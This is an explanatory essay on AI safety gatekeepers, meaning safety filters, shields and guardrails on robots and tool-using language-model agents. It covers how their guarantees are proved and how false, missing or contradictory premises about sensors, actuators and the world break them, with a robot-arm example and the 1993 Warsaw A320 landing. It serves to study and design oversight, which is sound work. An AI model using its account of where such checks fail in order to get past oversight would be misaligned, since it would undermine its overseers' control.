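# What a safety gatekeeper's proof assumes about sensors, actuators and the effects of permitted actions

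## What a gatekeeper does and what is proved about it

A gatekeeper is a component that stands between an AI system and whatever that system can affect. The AI system, known as the guarded system, proposes an action, such as moving a robot arm or sending a payment, and the gatekeeper permits it, blocks it or replaces it with another. Control engineers call this component a safety filter. Researchers in reinforcement learning (training a system by trial, error and reward) call it a shield, and people who build software agents call it a guardrail or runtime gate.

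Gatekeepers are attractive because they can be far simpler than the systems they guard. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues argued in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) that a learning algorithm may be too complex to analyse while the few rules that matter most for safety remain manageable. Designers can then prove that the gatekeeper and the guarded system together never produce a forbidden outcome, whatever the guarded system proposes. This proof applies to a mathematical description of the world, so its practical value depends on how well that description fits the real world.

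### Where the idea comes from

The idea of a gatekeeper appeared first in computer security. In the early 1970s, designers of shared computers described the reference monitor, a small trusted part of the machine that checks each request by a program to read or change something. They required that no request bypass it, a property that security engineers call complete mediation. Theorists later worked out which rules such a monitor can enforce. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, credits Schneider's 2000 work with the basic result that a monitor that watches a program run can enforce only safety properties, which are rules of the form "this never happens".

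The problem is harder in aviation and robotics, because an aircraft in flight cannot halt. Engineers in these fields pair a capable controller that they do not fully trust with a simple backup that they do trust, and they switch to the backup while it can still recover the situation. For aircraft and spacecraft, this practice is called run time assurance, which Hobbs, Feron and colleagues (2021) introduce in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*. In reinforcement learning, Alshiekh and colleagues attached a shield to a system that was still learning, so that the system followed the rules both during and after training.

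In 2024 the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, launched a programme around what Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, called a gatekeeper. This was to be an AI, built with the help of the most advanced models, that would work out the real-world consequences of another AI's actions and keep it within agreed limits. ARIA has since changed the programme's direction, as Ammann explains in the 2026 version of *Safeguarded AI*. Language models have meanwhile begun to act through tools that send email, edit files and call outside services. *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) applies the control engineers' filter to such agents, and Ray lists a dozen or so guardrail systems for them, most from 2025 and 2026. Many of these systems inspect each tool call before it runs.

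### One cycle, on a robot arm

A learned program steers a robot arm at a bench where a person also works. The safety rule is that the arm must stop before the person can reach it. Factories usually enforce this rule with a light curtain around the arm, which stops it when anything crosses the beams. *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm and Althoff, 2022) presents a gatekeeper that interferes less. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) explains how that gatekeeper works and extends it to permit contact too gentle to injure. Gatekeepers of this type let an arm keep moving with a person only about 20 centimetres away, if they continuously receive measurements of the person's position.

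The guarded system supplies a goal, and the gatekeeper computes the movement towards it for one short time step. It then adds a complete braking manoeuvre along the same path. Using the measured pose of the person, it calculates the space the arm could occupy from now until it has stopped, and the space the person's body could occupy in the same period if no part of it moves faster than 1.6 metres per second. If the two regions do not overlap, the gatekeeper permits the step and keeps the new braking manoeuvre in reserve. If they overlap, it discards the step and runs the last braking manoeuvre it verified.

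If one step plus braking takes 0.3 seconds, for example, a hand can travel 0.48 metres in that time. The gatekeeper must therefore assume that the hand could be anywhere within 0.48 metres of its current position, plus an allowance for measurement error and delay.

Checking that the next step is safe is useless without also checking that the system can still stop safely afterwards. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down long before the edge, when nothing abnormal has happened yet. A check that looked only at the next instant would allow every action until none could keep the car from going over.

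*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the general form of the check. The gatekeeper simulates the guarded system's plan for some time and then the fallback, the controller that takes over when a proposal fails. It accepts the combination if the whole path stays within the permitted states and ends in an invariant set, a set of safe states in which the fallback can hold the system for good. For the arm, that set is standstill. One algorithm in the paper's comparison, also named "gatekeeper", searches for the latest moment at which the fallback could still take over. Model predictive shielding is a special case of this algorithm that tests only a switch at the next update. Kim and colleagues also point out that because such methods test whether the fallback would succeed, they may step in when the guarded system would have been fine on its own.

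Gatekeepers differ in what they do with a rejected proposal. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, divide a safety filter into a fallback, a monitor that checks proposals, and an intervention scheme that overrides rejected ones. The scheme can switch to the fallback at the last moment, which leaves the guarded system the most freedom but can make a machine jerk back and forth if the proposals keep pushing it towards the safety boundary. It can instead search for the acceptable action closest to the proposed one, which gives smoother corrections.

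The check also has to finish in time. In one design Dalrymple describes, a check that fails or overruns triggers the backup controller, which the previous check has already shown can recover. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, describes a related precaution in which each batch of proposed actions has an expiry time, after which the system withholds the batch unless a new check clears it.

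### A gate on an assistant that sends email and transfers money

Ray's running example applies the cycle to software. An assistant built on a language model acts for a user through two tools, one that sends email and one that transfers money. It must never email personal information to a recipient who is not on an approved list. The total it transfers to any one recipient in a day must not exceed a cap. After the user revokes its access, it must send nothing further.

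The state this gate reads is the history of actions that have already taken effect. Suppose the daily cap is £1,000 and the assistant has paid a plumber £700 today. A proposed transfer of £400 fails the check, and the gate can block it or substitute a transfer of £300. The count resets each day, so the gate also needs a trustworthy clock.

Enforcing these rules doesn't require anything like a braking manoeuvre. Ray treats a blocked call as an action with no external effect, and doing nothing cannot break a rule of the form "this never happens". A moving arm or a self-driving car cannot safely do nothing in this way. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) observes that nobody can safely disable a self-driving car's controller while the car is in use.

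Gates of this kind cannot enforce some reasonable rules, such as Ray's example that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. When the assistant proposes a payment, the gate cannot determine whether the confirmation will come. It cannot take the money back after permitting the payment, and blocking the payment would interfere with an assistant that might have complied.

### World model, safety specification and verifier

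Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues call an AI system "guaranteed safe" when it comes with a quantitative guarantee made from three components.

The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the world. It takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and the next observation. It returns a set because modellers cannot put a probability on everything. For example, they may not know how likely a person is to reach left rather than right, and the guarantee should then hold in both cases.

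The *safety specification* describes which effects are acceptable. It assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of a world model and a policy, which is the rule the AI system uses to choose its actions. The number might be the probability that someone comes to harm.

The *verifier* computes or bounds that number and supplies evidence that others can audit, ideally a formal proof. The guarantee holds if the number falls within a permissible range.

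For the arm, the world model contains the arm's geometry and dynamics and the claim about 1.6 metres per second. The specification is that the arm must be at a standstill before contact, and the verifier is the calculation that checks for an overlap. Verifiers can run before or during deployment, and a gatekeeper verifies actions one at a time during operation.

A specification that concerns only outputs needs no world model. For example, the gatekeeper can check "Send nothing after the user revokes access" against the order of events in its own log. But the user may also want no stranger ever to learn their home address. Whether an email would reveal the address to a stranger depends on who reads the recipient's inbox and what they forward, and the text of the email doesn't contain that information. To judge the email, the gatekeeper needs a world model, which takes an output and returns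 its consequences. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues argue that without a world model one can verify only relations between inputs and outputs, whereas harm depends on outcomes.

The ARIA thesis contains a specification of the outcome type. It requires the probability that the AI harms someone who would have been unharmed had it done nothing to stay below 1 in 10,000. To evaluate this, the verifier must query the world model twice, once with the AI acting and once with it idle.

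Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues also say that the world model should cover every potential future effect that bears on the specification. Where feasible, it should over-approximate those effects, which means allowing at least everything that could really happen. The verifier cannot check whether the world model meets this condition, because it takes the model as an input and has nothing to compare it with.

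### The form of the theorem

Proofs about gatekeepers take much the same form in every field. They show that, in the model, the resulting behaviour satisfies the specification for every sequence of proposals. Borquez and Fisac (2026), in *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies*, give a version short enough to set out in full. They write it for the gatekeeper's information about the state, but the same logic applies to the state itself, and that version is easier to follow.

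Let x be the state, u an action and d a disturbance, which stands for modelling error and outside influences. The model consists of a function f, which gives the next state f(x, u, d), and a set D of the disturbances that can occur. Some states count as failures. Let Ω be the set of states from which the fallback avoids failure for ever, whichever disturbances in D occur. The monitor assigns a number Δ(x, u) to each state and action, and the action passes if the number is zero or more. The theorem has four hypotheses:

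- If u passes in x, then x is not a failure, and f(x, u, d) lies in Ω for every d in D.
- If u passes in x, then the fallback's own action passes in the next state, for every d in D.
- If the fallback's action passes in x, then so does the action that the gatekeeper finally executes, whatever the proposal was.
- The fallback's action passes in the starting state.

It follows by induction that no failure ever occurs. In the starting state the fallback's action passes, so the executed action passes too. The starting state is therefore not a failure, and the fallback's action passes again in the next state. The same reasoning applies to every later state. Thumm and Althoff argue the same way for the arm, which starts at rest and still has a verified stop available after every permitted step.

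The proof assumes only that the guarded system proposes actions. It therefore holds even if the system is badly trained, faulty or searching for ways to do damage, and nobody has to understand how the system works. *Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (2026) extends the result to specifications about the order and timing of events, again for any guarded system. According to *Human-AI Safety* (2024), the fallback can also be arbitrary, as long as the monitor correctly predicts whether it will succeed. A poor fallback shrinks Ω and makes the gatekeeper stricter, but the proof still holds.

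For the assistant, Ray calls a gate sound if, for every stream of proposals, the actions that take effect never break the policy. A gate that blocks everything is sound, so Ray also requires transparency, which means that the gate must leave a fully compliant stream unchanged. Ray proves that a gate can meet both requirements for exactly those safety properties whose violations it can recognise from the history before they happen. The proof assumes correct answers to questions such as whether an email contains personal information. In practice an imperfect classifier supplies the answers, and a cautious gate can then stop the agent from completing tasks. In Ray's tests on a language-model agent under attack, the stricter of two such gates cut successful attacks from 45 to 4 in 949 episodes, but it also blocked 78% of the agent's calls, and the share of tasks completed fell from 25% to 18%.

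The guarantee holds only for the f and D in the model. Borquez and Fisac illustrate this limit with a simulated race car. A learned driver without a gatekeeper crashed in 45 of 60 laps on tracks harder than those it had trained on. With a gatekeeper whose model matched the simulator, it crashed in none. Borquez and Fisac then lowered the tyre friction from 1.05 to 0.6 without updating the gatekeeper's model. The car crashed in 10 of 60 laps when the gatekeeper was set to intervene late, and in none when it was set to intervene early. This was a small test on three tracks. The proof still held for a car with a friction coefficient of 1.05 but no longer applied to the car being tested, so the early setting prevented crashes because of its wide margin.

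## Where the world enters the proof

A gatekeeper's proof assumes many facts about the world, such as the race car's tyre friction. Engineers who write software for aircraft and medical devices find such facts systematically by tracing a signal from the physical world into the program and back out, and writing down what must be true at each step.

### Four variables and an entailment

The computer scientist David Parnas divided this route into four kinds of variable. *Monitored* variables are the physical quantities that a system measures, such as the true distance between a hand and a robot arm. *Input* variables are the digital values that the sensors record for them. *Output* variables are the digital commands that the program issues, and *controlled* variables are the physical quantities that the actuators set, such as the torque at each joint. The program handles only input and output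 variables, but safety requirements concern the physical quantities.

Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, who studied how engineers should write down what a system is for, described what has to fill this gap in "Four dark corners of requirements engineering" (1997). A *requirement* describes the world as its users want it to be. *Domain knowledge* describes the world as it is, whatever the program does. A *specification* describes what the program must do at its boundary with the world. Domain knowledge D and specification S must together entail the requirement R:

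D, S ⊢ R

Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, teach this condition as the Zave–Jackson validation formula.

The light curtain around a factory robot is a simple case. The requirement is that the arm stops before a hand can reach it, and the specification is that the controller sends a stop command whenever the curtain signals a broken beam. Meeting the specification guarantees the requirement only if a hand cannot get in without breaking a beam, the curtain signals every broken beam, and the arm stops before a hand can cover the distance from the curtain. These three statements are domain knowledge, and inspecting the controller's code cannot confirm them. In a summary of the paper in *Foundations of Requirements Engineering*, Zave goes as far as to say that, for requirements, the environment "is the only thing".

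### Eight variables

Shankar, Bhatt and colleagues (2022), in *DesCert*, split domain knowledge into separate terms. Their report comes from a project led by the research institute SRI International to make safety-critical software cheaper to certify. They add four variables to Parnas's: the *environment* (terrain, wind, friction), the *pose* of the machine (its position, temperature and so on), the *commands* an operator gives and the *display* the operator reads. Their claim for a whole system has this form:

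World model **and** plant model **and** sensor accuracy **and** actuator response **and** controller output **and** operator model **imply** the requirement.

"Plant" is the control engineers' word for the machine under control. The table applies each term to the robot arm.

| Term | Variables it relates | On the robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| World model | environment | No part of a person moves faster than 1.6 metres per second |
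| Plant model | environment, controlled, pose, monitored | Given torques at the joints produce given movements |
| Sensor accuracy | monitored, input | The measured position of the person is right within a stated error and delay |
| Actuator response | output, controlled | A braking command produces at least a stated braking torque |
| Controller output | input, command, output, display | The gatekeeper permits a step only if the two regions do not overlap |
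| Operator model | display, command | Any proposal at all may arrive |

Shankar and colleagues use "world model" for the surroundings only. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues use the term more broadly, to cover the first four rows of the table.

In the last row, commands come from the guarded system instead of an operator. Designers usually have to assume something about an operator, for instance that certain commands never arrive in certain modes, but a gatekeeper's proof needs no such assumption about the guarded system.

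A proof about the gatekeeper's code establishes only the controller row. Shankar and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own work. They tested their methods on a fail-safe module for a small rotorcraft. The module makes the craft return, hover or land when it loses its GPS signal, runs low on battery or strays outside its permitted area. The first phase of the project dealt mainly with the controller term. Even the argument for that term assumes that each software component runs on schedule and that messages between components arrive within a set time, and both assumptions depend on the hardware.

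Ladkin (1996), in an essay on two aircraft accidents, explains why proof stops at this point. Requirements, design and code are all descriptions, and one description can logically imply another, so engineers can in principle prove each link between them. The last description in the chain is of physical parts, and logic normally cannot guarantee that the parts will behave as described.

Shankar and colleagues work through a thermostat, which is simple enough to show every premise. The requirement is that the room stays between two temperatures, Low and High. The thermostat switches the heater on when the reading falls below Low + Δ, where Δ is a safety margin. Suppose the reading can be wrong by ε degrees, the room can cool by at most ρ degrees per second, and up to τ seconds can pass before the heater responds. The room may already be at Low + Δ − ε when the reading crosses the threshold,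 and it may cool by a further ρτ before the heater comes on. It therefore stays above Low if

Δ ≥ ε + ρτ.

With the sampling and message delays in the report's example, τ is about 0.7 seconds. Suppose that Low is 18 degrees, the thermometer is accurate to half a degree and the room cools by at most 0.02 degrees per second. The margin must then be at least 0.514 degrees, so a designer might set the heater to switch on at 18.52. If someone then moves the thermometer above a radiator, where it reads two degrees too high, the room can fall to about 16.5 degrees. That is below Low, even though the proof that the code switches the heater on at every reading below 18.52 is still correct.

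### False, missing and contradictory premises

The thermometer above the radiator makes a stated premise false, as the lower tyre friction did for the race car. The same thing happened to NASA in January 1995, when an X-31 research aircraft crashed in California. Ice had blocked its pitot tube, which measures airspeed from the pressure of the oncoming air and fed the flight-control computer directly. According to Ladkin, the planners had considered icing but left the tube unheated and the software unchanged because they did not intend to fly in icing conditions. The aircraft flew into icing conditions anyway. Because the planners knew they were assuming there would be no icing, someone could have checked the weather against that assumption.

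Nobody can check a premise this way if it was left out, and the thermostat example appears to leave one out. To show that the room never gets hotter than High, Shankar and colleagues rely on the heater switching off in time. Their assumptions limit how fast the room can warm or cool, but none of them states that the room stops warming when the heater is off. On a hot afternoon, the sun could heat the room past High even with the heater off.

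A formal proof will expose such a gap if the model allows heat to come from the sun. If the heater is the only source of heat in the model, the proof succeeds, and the premise that nothing else warms the room is built into the model's structure without appearing on any list of assumptions. Similarly, if a model of the robot arm's workspace contains exactly one person, the proof depends on the unlisted premise that nobody else in the factory enters the workspace.

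Ladkin argues that no test can establish that the requirements for a control system are complete. Engineers have only rules of thumb, such as writing the requirements in two different notations, trying to prove the two versions equivalent, and filling the gaps they find.

Premises can also contradict one another. No situation then satisfies them all, so the implication is true whatever the requirement is. Shankar and colleagues assume that the room warms by at least some minimum rate when the heater is on, and that its temperature never changes faster than some maximum rate. They set the minimum below the maximum. If a typing error made the minimum 0.02 degrees per second and the maximum 0.01, no room could meet both conditions with the heater on. A proof checker would then accept a proof that such a room stays below High, but also a proof that it reaches a thousand degrees.

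This mistake is easier to rule out than a missing premise. Ladkin calls a specification consistent if at least one possible behaviour satisfies it, so a designer can show consistency by giving an example of such a behaviour. For the thermostat, the example should include a period with the heater on, because the faulty premises also hold in a room whose heater never runs.

A gatekeeper can run into contradictions during operation as well. Suppose the robot arm's gatekeeper locates a hand with two cameras, each assumed to be accurate to 5 centimetres, and takes the hand to be in the region where the two estimates agree. If one camera slips on its mount and the estimates end up 20 centimetres apart, that region is empty. No movement of the arm can overlap with an empty region, so the check passes every movement. The designer has to add a separate test for an empty region and treat it as a failure.

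### Searching for an assumption that is strong enough

A few lines of algebra show how good a thermostat's thermometer must be. But when a controller contains a neural network or large lookup tables, its designers may not know what it requires from its surroundings. *Mining Environment Assumptions for Cyber-Physical System Models* (Mohammadinejad, Deshmukh and Puranic, 2020) describes a program that searches for those requirements.

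The program starts from a simulation model of the component and a requirement on its outputs. It searches for an *environment assumption*, a condition on the inputs alone such that every input signal satisfying it produces an output that meets the requirement. The requirement and the assumption are both formulas in signal temporal logic, a notation for describing how quantities vary over time. In the simplest example, a component delays its input by one second. If the output must stay positive from second 1 to second 100, it is enough for the input to stay positive from second 0 to second 99.

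The search first runs the model on random inputs and labels each one good or bad according to the output. It then works through possible formulas, from shorter to longer, and adjusts the numbers in each to separate the good inputs from the bad. When a formula separates them accurately enough, a program called a falsifier looks for an input that satisfies the formula but produces a bad output. If the falsifier finds one, that input joins the bad examples and the search resumes. If it finds none within a fixed number of simulations, the search returns the formula.

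The accuracy test matters because a contradictory assumption would satisfy the definition. No input meets a contradiction, so none can meet it and lead to a bad output. But a contradiction would classify every good input as bad, so it would fail the accuracy test. The preference for short formulas also helps, because engineers can read a short condition and argue about whether it is realistic.

The result is weaker than a proof because a falsifier can run out of simulations before it finds a bad input. The result also depends on the model of the component. Designers can use Mohammadinejad and colleagues' method to learn what the surroundings must be like for the component to work, but they still have to find out whether the actual surroundings meet those conditions.

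### The landing at Warsaw

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, ran off the end of the runway, struck an earth bank and caught fire. Two of the 70 people on board died. For about nine seconds after the first main wheels touched the runway, an interlock had blocked two of the aircraft's three braking systems. The interlock acted as a gatekeeper, letting the crew's commands through only when certain sensor readings met a fixed condition.

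The two systems were the ground spoilers and the thrust reversers. Spoilers are panels on the wings that destroy lift and so press the aircraft onto its wheels, and reversers turn the engines' thrust forwards. Either can be catastrophic in flight, so the interlock released them only on evidence that the aircraft had landed. The official inquiry, Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994), gives the exact conditions:

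- The spoilers could open if the shock absorbers on both main landing-gear legs had compressed, which took a load of at least 6,300 kilograms on each, or if the wheels on both legs were turning faster than 72 knots.
- The reversers could open only if both shock absorbers had compressed.

The crew had no way to override either condition.

The right main leg touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway. The nose wheel followed three seconds later, and a second after that the crew had selected full reverse thrust. The left main leg registered contact nine seconds after the right, at 1,525 metres. The spoilers were fully open two seconds later. The wheel brakes, which depended on wheel speed, began to work about four seconds after the left leg touched. The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots and hit the bank 90 metres further on.

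Most terms of the eight-variable formula held during those nine seconds. The sensors were accurate, since the left leg's switch indicated no compression and the leg had not compressed. The controller followed its specification, and the actuators responded promptly once the commands reached them. The plant model's premise was in effect that an aircraft on the runway either compresses both shock absorbers or spins its wheels up to 72 knots, which was false because this aircraft was on the runway and did neither.

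The reason was mostly speed. Leyman, who had worked on the A320's landing gear at British Aerospace, estimated in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence* (1996) that at 152 knots, roughly the airspeed at first contact, the wings were still carrying 51.5 tonnes of the aircraft's weight. That left 7.3 tonnes on the wheels, less than the minimum of 12.6 tonnes needed to compress both main legs. The crew had also banked to the right to counter a crosswind, which kept the left leg off the ground. Leyman estimated that even a level landing would have delayed braking by about four seconds. The alternative condition was not met either, because worn tyres were sliding on a film of water instead of turning.

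The formula's operator model failed too. Lufthansa's manual allowed pilots to add up to 20 knots to their approach speed when they expected windshear (a sudden change in the wind), which other aircraft had reported that afternoon. Leyman calculated that the braking logic would work up to 23 knots above the normal approach speed, 3 knots over the airline's limit. An assumption search might return a condition like this 23-knot limit. The A320 came in about 29 knots above the normal speed, with a tailwind well over the 10 knots that the manual allowed.

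The interlock still did its job of preventing either system from deploying in flight. For that, it only had to be true that if both legs have compressed, the aircraft is on the ground, and it was. Stopping on the runway depends on the reverse, that if the aircraft is on the ground, both legs have compressed or the wheels are turning fast enough. That was false here. A proof that the spoilers never open in the air would not have shown whether they open on the runway.

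The braking logic was one cause among several. The Main Commission put the crew's decisions first and named the aircraft's design as a contributing influence. Höhl and Ladkin (1997) drew a graph of the accident's causes. *An Example of Why-Because Analysis*, a textbook chapter on the same crash, describes the test they used: A is a cause of B if B would not have occurred without A, with everything else the same. Their graph traces the crash back to the passing storm front, the weather reporting, the crew's handling of the approach and the water on the runway, as well as the braking logic. It also includes the condition of the runway surface and the earth bank, which the airport authority had built to carry radio equipment. The official report mentions these two causes but leaves them out of its conclusions. Höhl and Ladkin argue that the overrun might have been a minor incident if there had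 been open ground beyond the runway. They think that commentators who treated the braking logic as the main cause were probably wrong.

Leyman's calculations support this view. If the brakes had come on at once and nothing else had changed, the aircraft would have stopped 2,745 metres along the runway, 55 metres before the end. If the crew had kept to the airline's limits for speed and tailwind, both legs would have compressed and it would have stopped at 2,225 metres. If it had not slid on water, it would have stopped at about 2,350. Leyman had to guess some of the inputs, and the 55-metre margin is well within the possible error. Still, the delay used up about 750 metres of runway, and on these figures removing it could have prevented the crash.

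A gatekeeper can therefore do harm by blocking an action. Its designers need to specify what must happen as well as what must not, and to check the premises behind both. At Warsaw the two aims conflicted, because any change that makes spoilers easier to release on the runway also makes them easier to release in the air. The Main Commission recommended that Airbus study an emergency override. An override would have relied on the crew, who wrongly believed that both main legs were on the ground. Leyman mentions that the logic on the larger A330 and A340 accepts one main leg and the nose wheel as evidence of landing. He had also heard informally that Airbus had since changed the A320 so that it sheds part of its lift at touchdown but keeps enough for the pilots to abandon the landing and climb away.

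## The premise that sensor readings are accurate

The theorem about gatekeepers is easiest to prove if the gatekeeper has the true state of the world, but a real gatekeeper has only sensor readings. Most safety filters assume perfect information about the state, which is rarely available in practice, as Rober, Jia and How (2026) point out in *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error*. Replacing perfect information with a weaker assumption changes which actions the gatekeeper can permit, and sometimes what can be proved.

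### Four strengths of the premise

Let x be the true state and y the reading, or the estimate that software computes from several readings. Designers use four versions of the premise that links them:

- *Exact readings*: y equals x.
- *Bounded error*: y differs from x by at most a known amount e.
- *Known error probabilities*: for each state s and each possible reading o, the designer knows Z(o | s), the probability of getting the reading o when the state is s.
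- *Interval error probabilities*: the designer knows only a lower and an upper limit for each Z(o | s).

Exact readings are a realistic premise for some software. For example, a payment gate that adds up the transfers it has permitted has no measurement error, because it measures nothing. Cameras and position sensors need a weaker version of the premise, which can either limit the size of errors without limiting how often small ones occur, or allow errors of any size and use probabilities to limit how often they occur.

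### Safe in every state that fits the reading

Suppose a position sensor is accurate to within e. After a reading y, the state must lie in the set

X(y) = {s : |s − y| ≤ e}.

The most permissive rule that preserves the guarantee is to permit an action only if it is safe in every state in X(y), the set of states consistent with the reading. The true state is in this set, so any action the rule permits is safe. A looser rule would permit an action that is unsafe in at least one of these states, and the gatekeeper cannot tell from the reading whether that state is the true one. Earlier readings can shrink the set, for instance by excluding positions that the robot could not have reached since then. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) contains computer-checked proofs that ground robots avoid both stationary and moving obstacles despite uncertain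 sensors.

The fallback must also be safe in every state consistent with the sensor reading, which can be hard to achieve. For example, a robot heading almost straight for a pillar may have a position error large enough that it could be slightly left or right of the pillar's centre. Steering left is correct in one case and may cause a collision in the other. Braking is safe in both cases, but a vehicle that cannot stop may have no action that is safe in both. *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2020) defines a robust filter as one that chooses a single control input that keeps the system safe in every state consistent with the estimate. Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, tested such a filter on a Segway that estimated its state with a stereo camera. Such a filter may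 not exist even for a system that is controllable with exact readings, and Rober and colleagues note that finding one gets harder as the error grows.

An approach that takes less computation checks the action only at the estimated state and adds a safety margin. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) shows that, with such a margin, the system stays within the original safe set while the estimation error is small. If the error exceeds a threshold, the system is guaranteed only to stay within a larger set, which includes some states that the designer meant to forbid.

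Rober and colleagues compared these approaches on a simulated drone that had to fly past an obstacle, with 1,000 flights for each method. At the larger of the two error levels they report, the drone collided in 17.7% of flights with a standard filter that treated the estimate as exact, and in 15.5% or 3.8% with filters that added a fixed margin, depending on the margin. With a filter that enforced the full rule, the drone never collided, but it failed to reach the goal in time in 2% of flights. Each decision took that filter 45 milliseconds, compared with half a millisecond for the standard filter. In a simulation with simpler dynamics, the filters that enforced the full rule did worse because they often failed to select a side on which to pass the obstacle.

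Rober and colleagues propose a compromise filter that takes the worst case over X(y) for the part of the motion that the chosen action does not affect, and uses the estimate for the action's effect. It had no collisions and took about 2 milliseconds. It can still choose an unsafe action, but a quick calculation afterwards can often confirm that the action meets the full rule.

The researchers also tested a learned version of the filter, which has no formal guarantee, on a four-legged robot. The robot estimated its position from its own movements and underestimated the distance it had walked by up to 18%. The researchers added a sideways error of 15 centimetres. The robot hit an obstacle in 3 of 10 trials with the standard filter and in none with the learned one. The researchers could give the learned filter a bound covering both errors because they had measured the first in earlier runs and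 added the second themselves. Someone who deploys such a robot has to find the bound without that knowledge. With an 18% error, the position could be off by 1.8 metres after a ten-metre walk, and the bound keeps growing until the robot gets a position fix from an outside source.

### Old readings

A reading describes the world at the moment the sensor took it. If it is τ seconds old, the gatekeeper has to consider every state the world could have reached in τ seconds from any state in X(y), given the commands already on their way to the actuators. It can permit a new action only if the action is safe in all of those states.

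The robot arm's hand could move 0.48 metres during one step and the braking that follows. If the measured position is accurate to 3 centimetres and is 0.1 seconds old, the gatekeeper must add 0.03 metres for the error and 0.16 metres for the delay, for a total of 0.67 metres.

Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation*, built shields that follow this rule and tested them in a driving simulator. In one scenario, a reckless automated driver approached a crosswalk, and a pedestrian could move up to 1 metre in any direction in each half-second step. With a delay of three steps, the pedestrian could be up to 3 metres from the last observed position. The shield started to brake earlier when the delay was longer. In a second scenario, with two cars at an intersection, the shield switched on and off several times in one run because it kept preparing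 for manoeuvres that the other car did not make. The shields prevented every collision in the scenarios tested, although the pedestrian shield occasionally reached a state in which its strategy contained no safe action. Cano Córdoba and colleagues attribute this to rounding positions and speeds to a grid. Computing the pedestrian shield took 0.8 seconds without a delay and 119 seconds with a delay of three steps.

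These shields rely on a known maximum delay. A camera that freezes and keeps sending its last image breaks that premise. The gatekeeper can detect the fault only if each image has a trustworthy time stamp.

Delay also affects the assistant that must send nothing after the user revokes its access. Suppose the gate checks the access status every two seconds. The user could have revoked access at any time since the last check, so a gate that applied the rule strictly would block every email. The designer could make the gate check the status just before each email, which would shorten the delay but not eliminate it. Otherwise the designer has to change the specification, for example to "send nothing later than two seconds after the user revokes access".

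### From possible states to probable states

Many gatekeepers get their readings from a neural network that interprets camera images. Such a network has no useful error bound, because it may label a scene "clear" when a person is in full view. If every state can produce every reading, then no reading rules out any state, and the bounded-error rule blocks any action that is unsafe in even one state.

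Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, ran into this problem with a simulated aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera. An earlier type of shield records only which states are possible, so it treated a state with a probability of 49% the same as one with a probability of 0.01%. It could not guarantee safety from any starting point, and it blocked nearly every run at the first step.

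The alternative is to compute a *belief*, a probability for each state given the readings so far. The gatekeeper updates the belief after each new reading using Bayes' rule. It multiplies each state's previous probability by the probability of the new reading in that state, then divides the results by their total so that they add up to 1. It permits an action if the states in which the action is safe have a combined probability above some threshold. *DeepDECS*, by Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues, uses measured uncertainty about a network's output in a related way, to construct controllers that take the network's mistakes into account.

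Suppose a camera watches the robot arm's workspace, and its network labels each image "clear" or "occupied". A person is present 5% of the time. When nobody is there, the network labels the image "clear" with probability 0.98. The arm may move at full speed only if the probability that nobody is present is at least 0.999. The network now reports "clear". If m is the miss rate, the probability of "clear" when a person is present, then

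P(nobody present | "clear") = (0.95 × 0.98) / (0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × m).

This reaches 0.999 only if m is below about 1.9%, so the decision depends on a number that someone has to measure.

Engineers test the network on 300 labelled images of people in the workspace, and it misses none. A network with a miss rate of 1% would also pass this test about one time in twenty, so the engineers can conclude, at 95% confidence, only that m is at most about 1%. With that value the formula gives 0.9995, and the gatekeeper permits the movement. If they had tested only 29 images, again without a miss, the limit would be about 10%, the formula would give 0.995, and the gatekeeper would block the movement. A gatekeeper that used the observed miss rate as its estimate of m would permit the movement in both cases, because that rate is zero. With no misses, 160 images are enough to meet the threshold.

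The 5% figure is also a premise. If a person is present 10% of the time, the result falls to 0.9989, so even the test with 300 images is not enough.

### Keeping a set of beliefs

Scarbro and Mangal turn this calculation into a gatekeeper for systems with many states and long sequences of readings. They assume that the designer knows exactly how actions change the state and has to learn only the error rates of perception.

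Before deployment, the designer collects labelled examples for every state and counts how often the network gives each reading. The standard Clopper–Pearson formula converts each count into lower and upper limits for Z(o | s). Scarbro and Mangal use two-sided intervals, which would put the limits in the camera example at 1.2% and 12% without changing either decision.

The intervals all have to be right at the same time, and a system with 16 states and 16 possible readings has 256 of them. To be 95% confident in all 256 by the simplest method, the designer has to limit each one's chance of error to about 0.02%. At that level, 300 images without a miss give an upper limit of about 3% on the miss rate, and the gatekeeper in the camera example would block the movement after all.

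During operation, the gatekeeper keeps every belief that some choice of error rates within the intervals could produce. In an example from the paper, a system has two states, and the probability of state 1 lies between 0.4 and 0.6. A reading arrives that has a probability of 0.7 to 0.9 in state 1 and 0.2 to 0.4 in state 2. The lowest possible new probability of state 1 combines 0.4, 0.7 and 0.4:

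(0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 0.54.

The highest is about 0.87. If an action is safe only in state 1, the gatekeeper uses the worst belief, 0.54. It permits the action if the threshold is 0.5 and blocks it if the threshold is 0.6.

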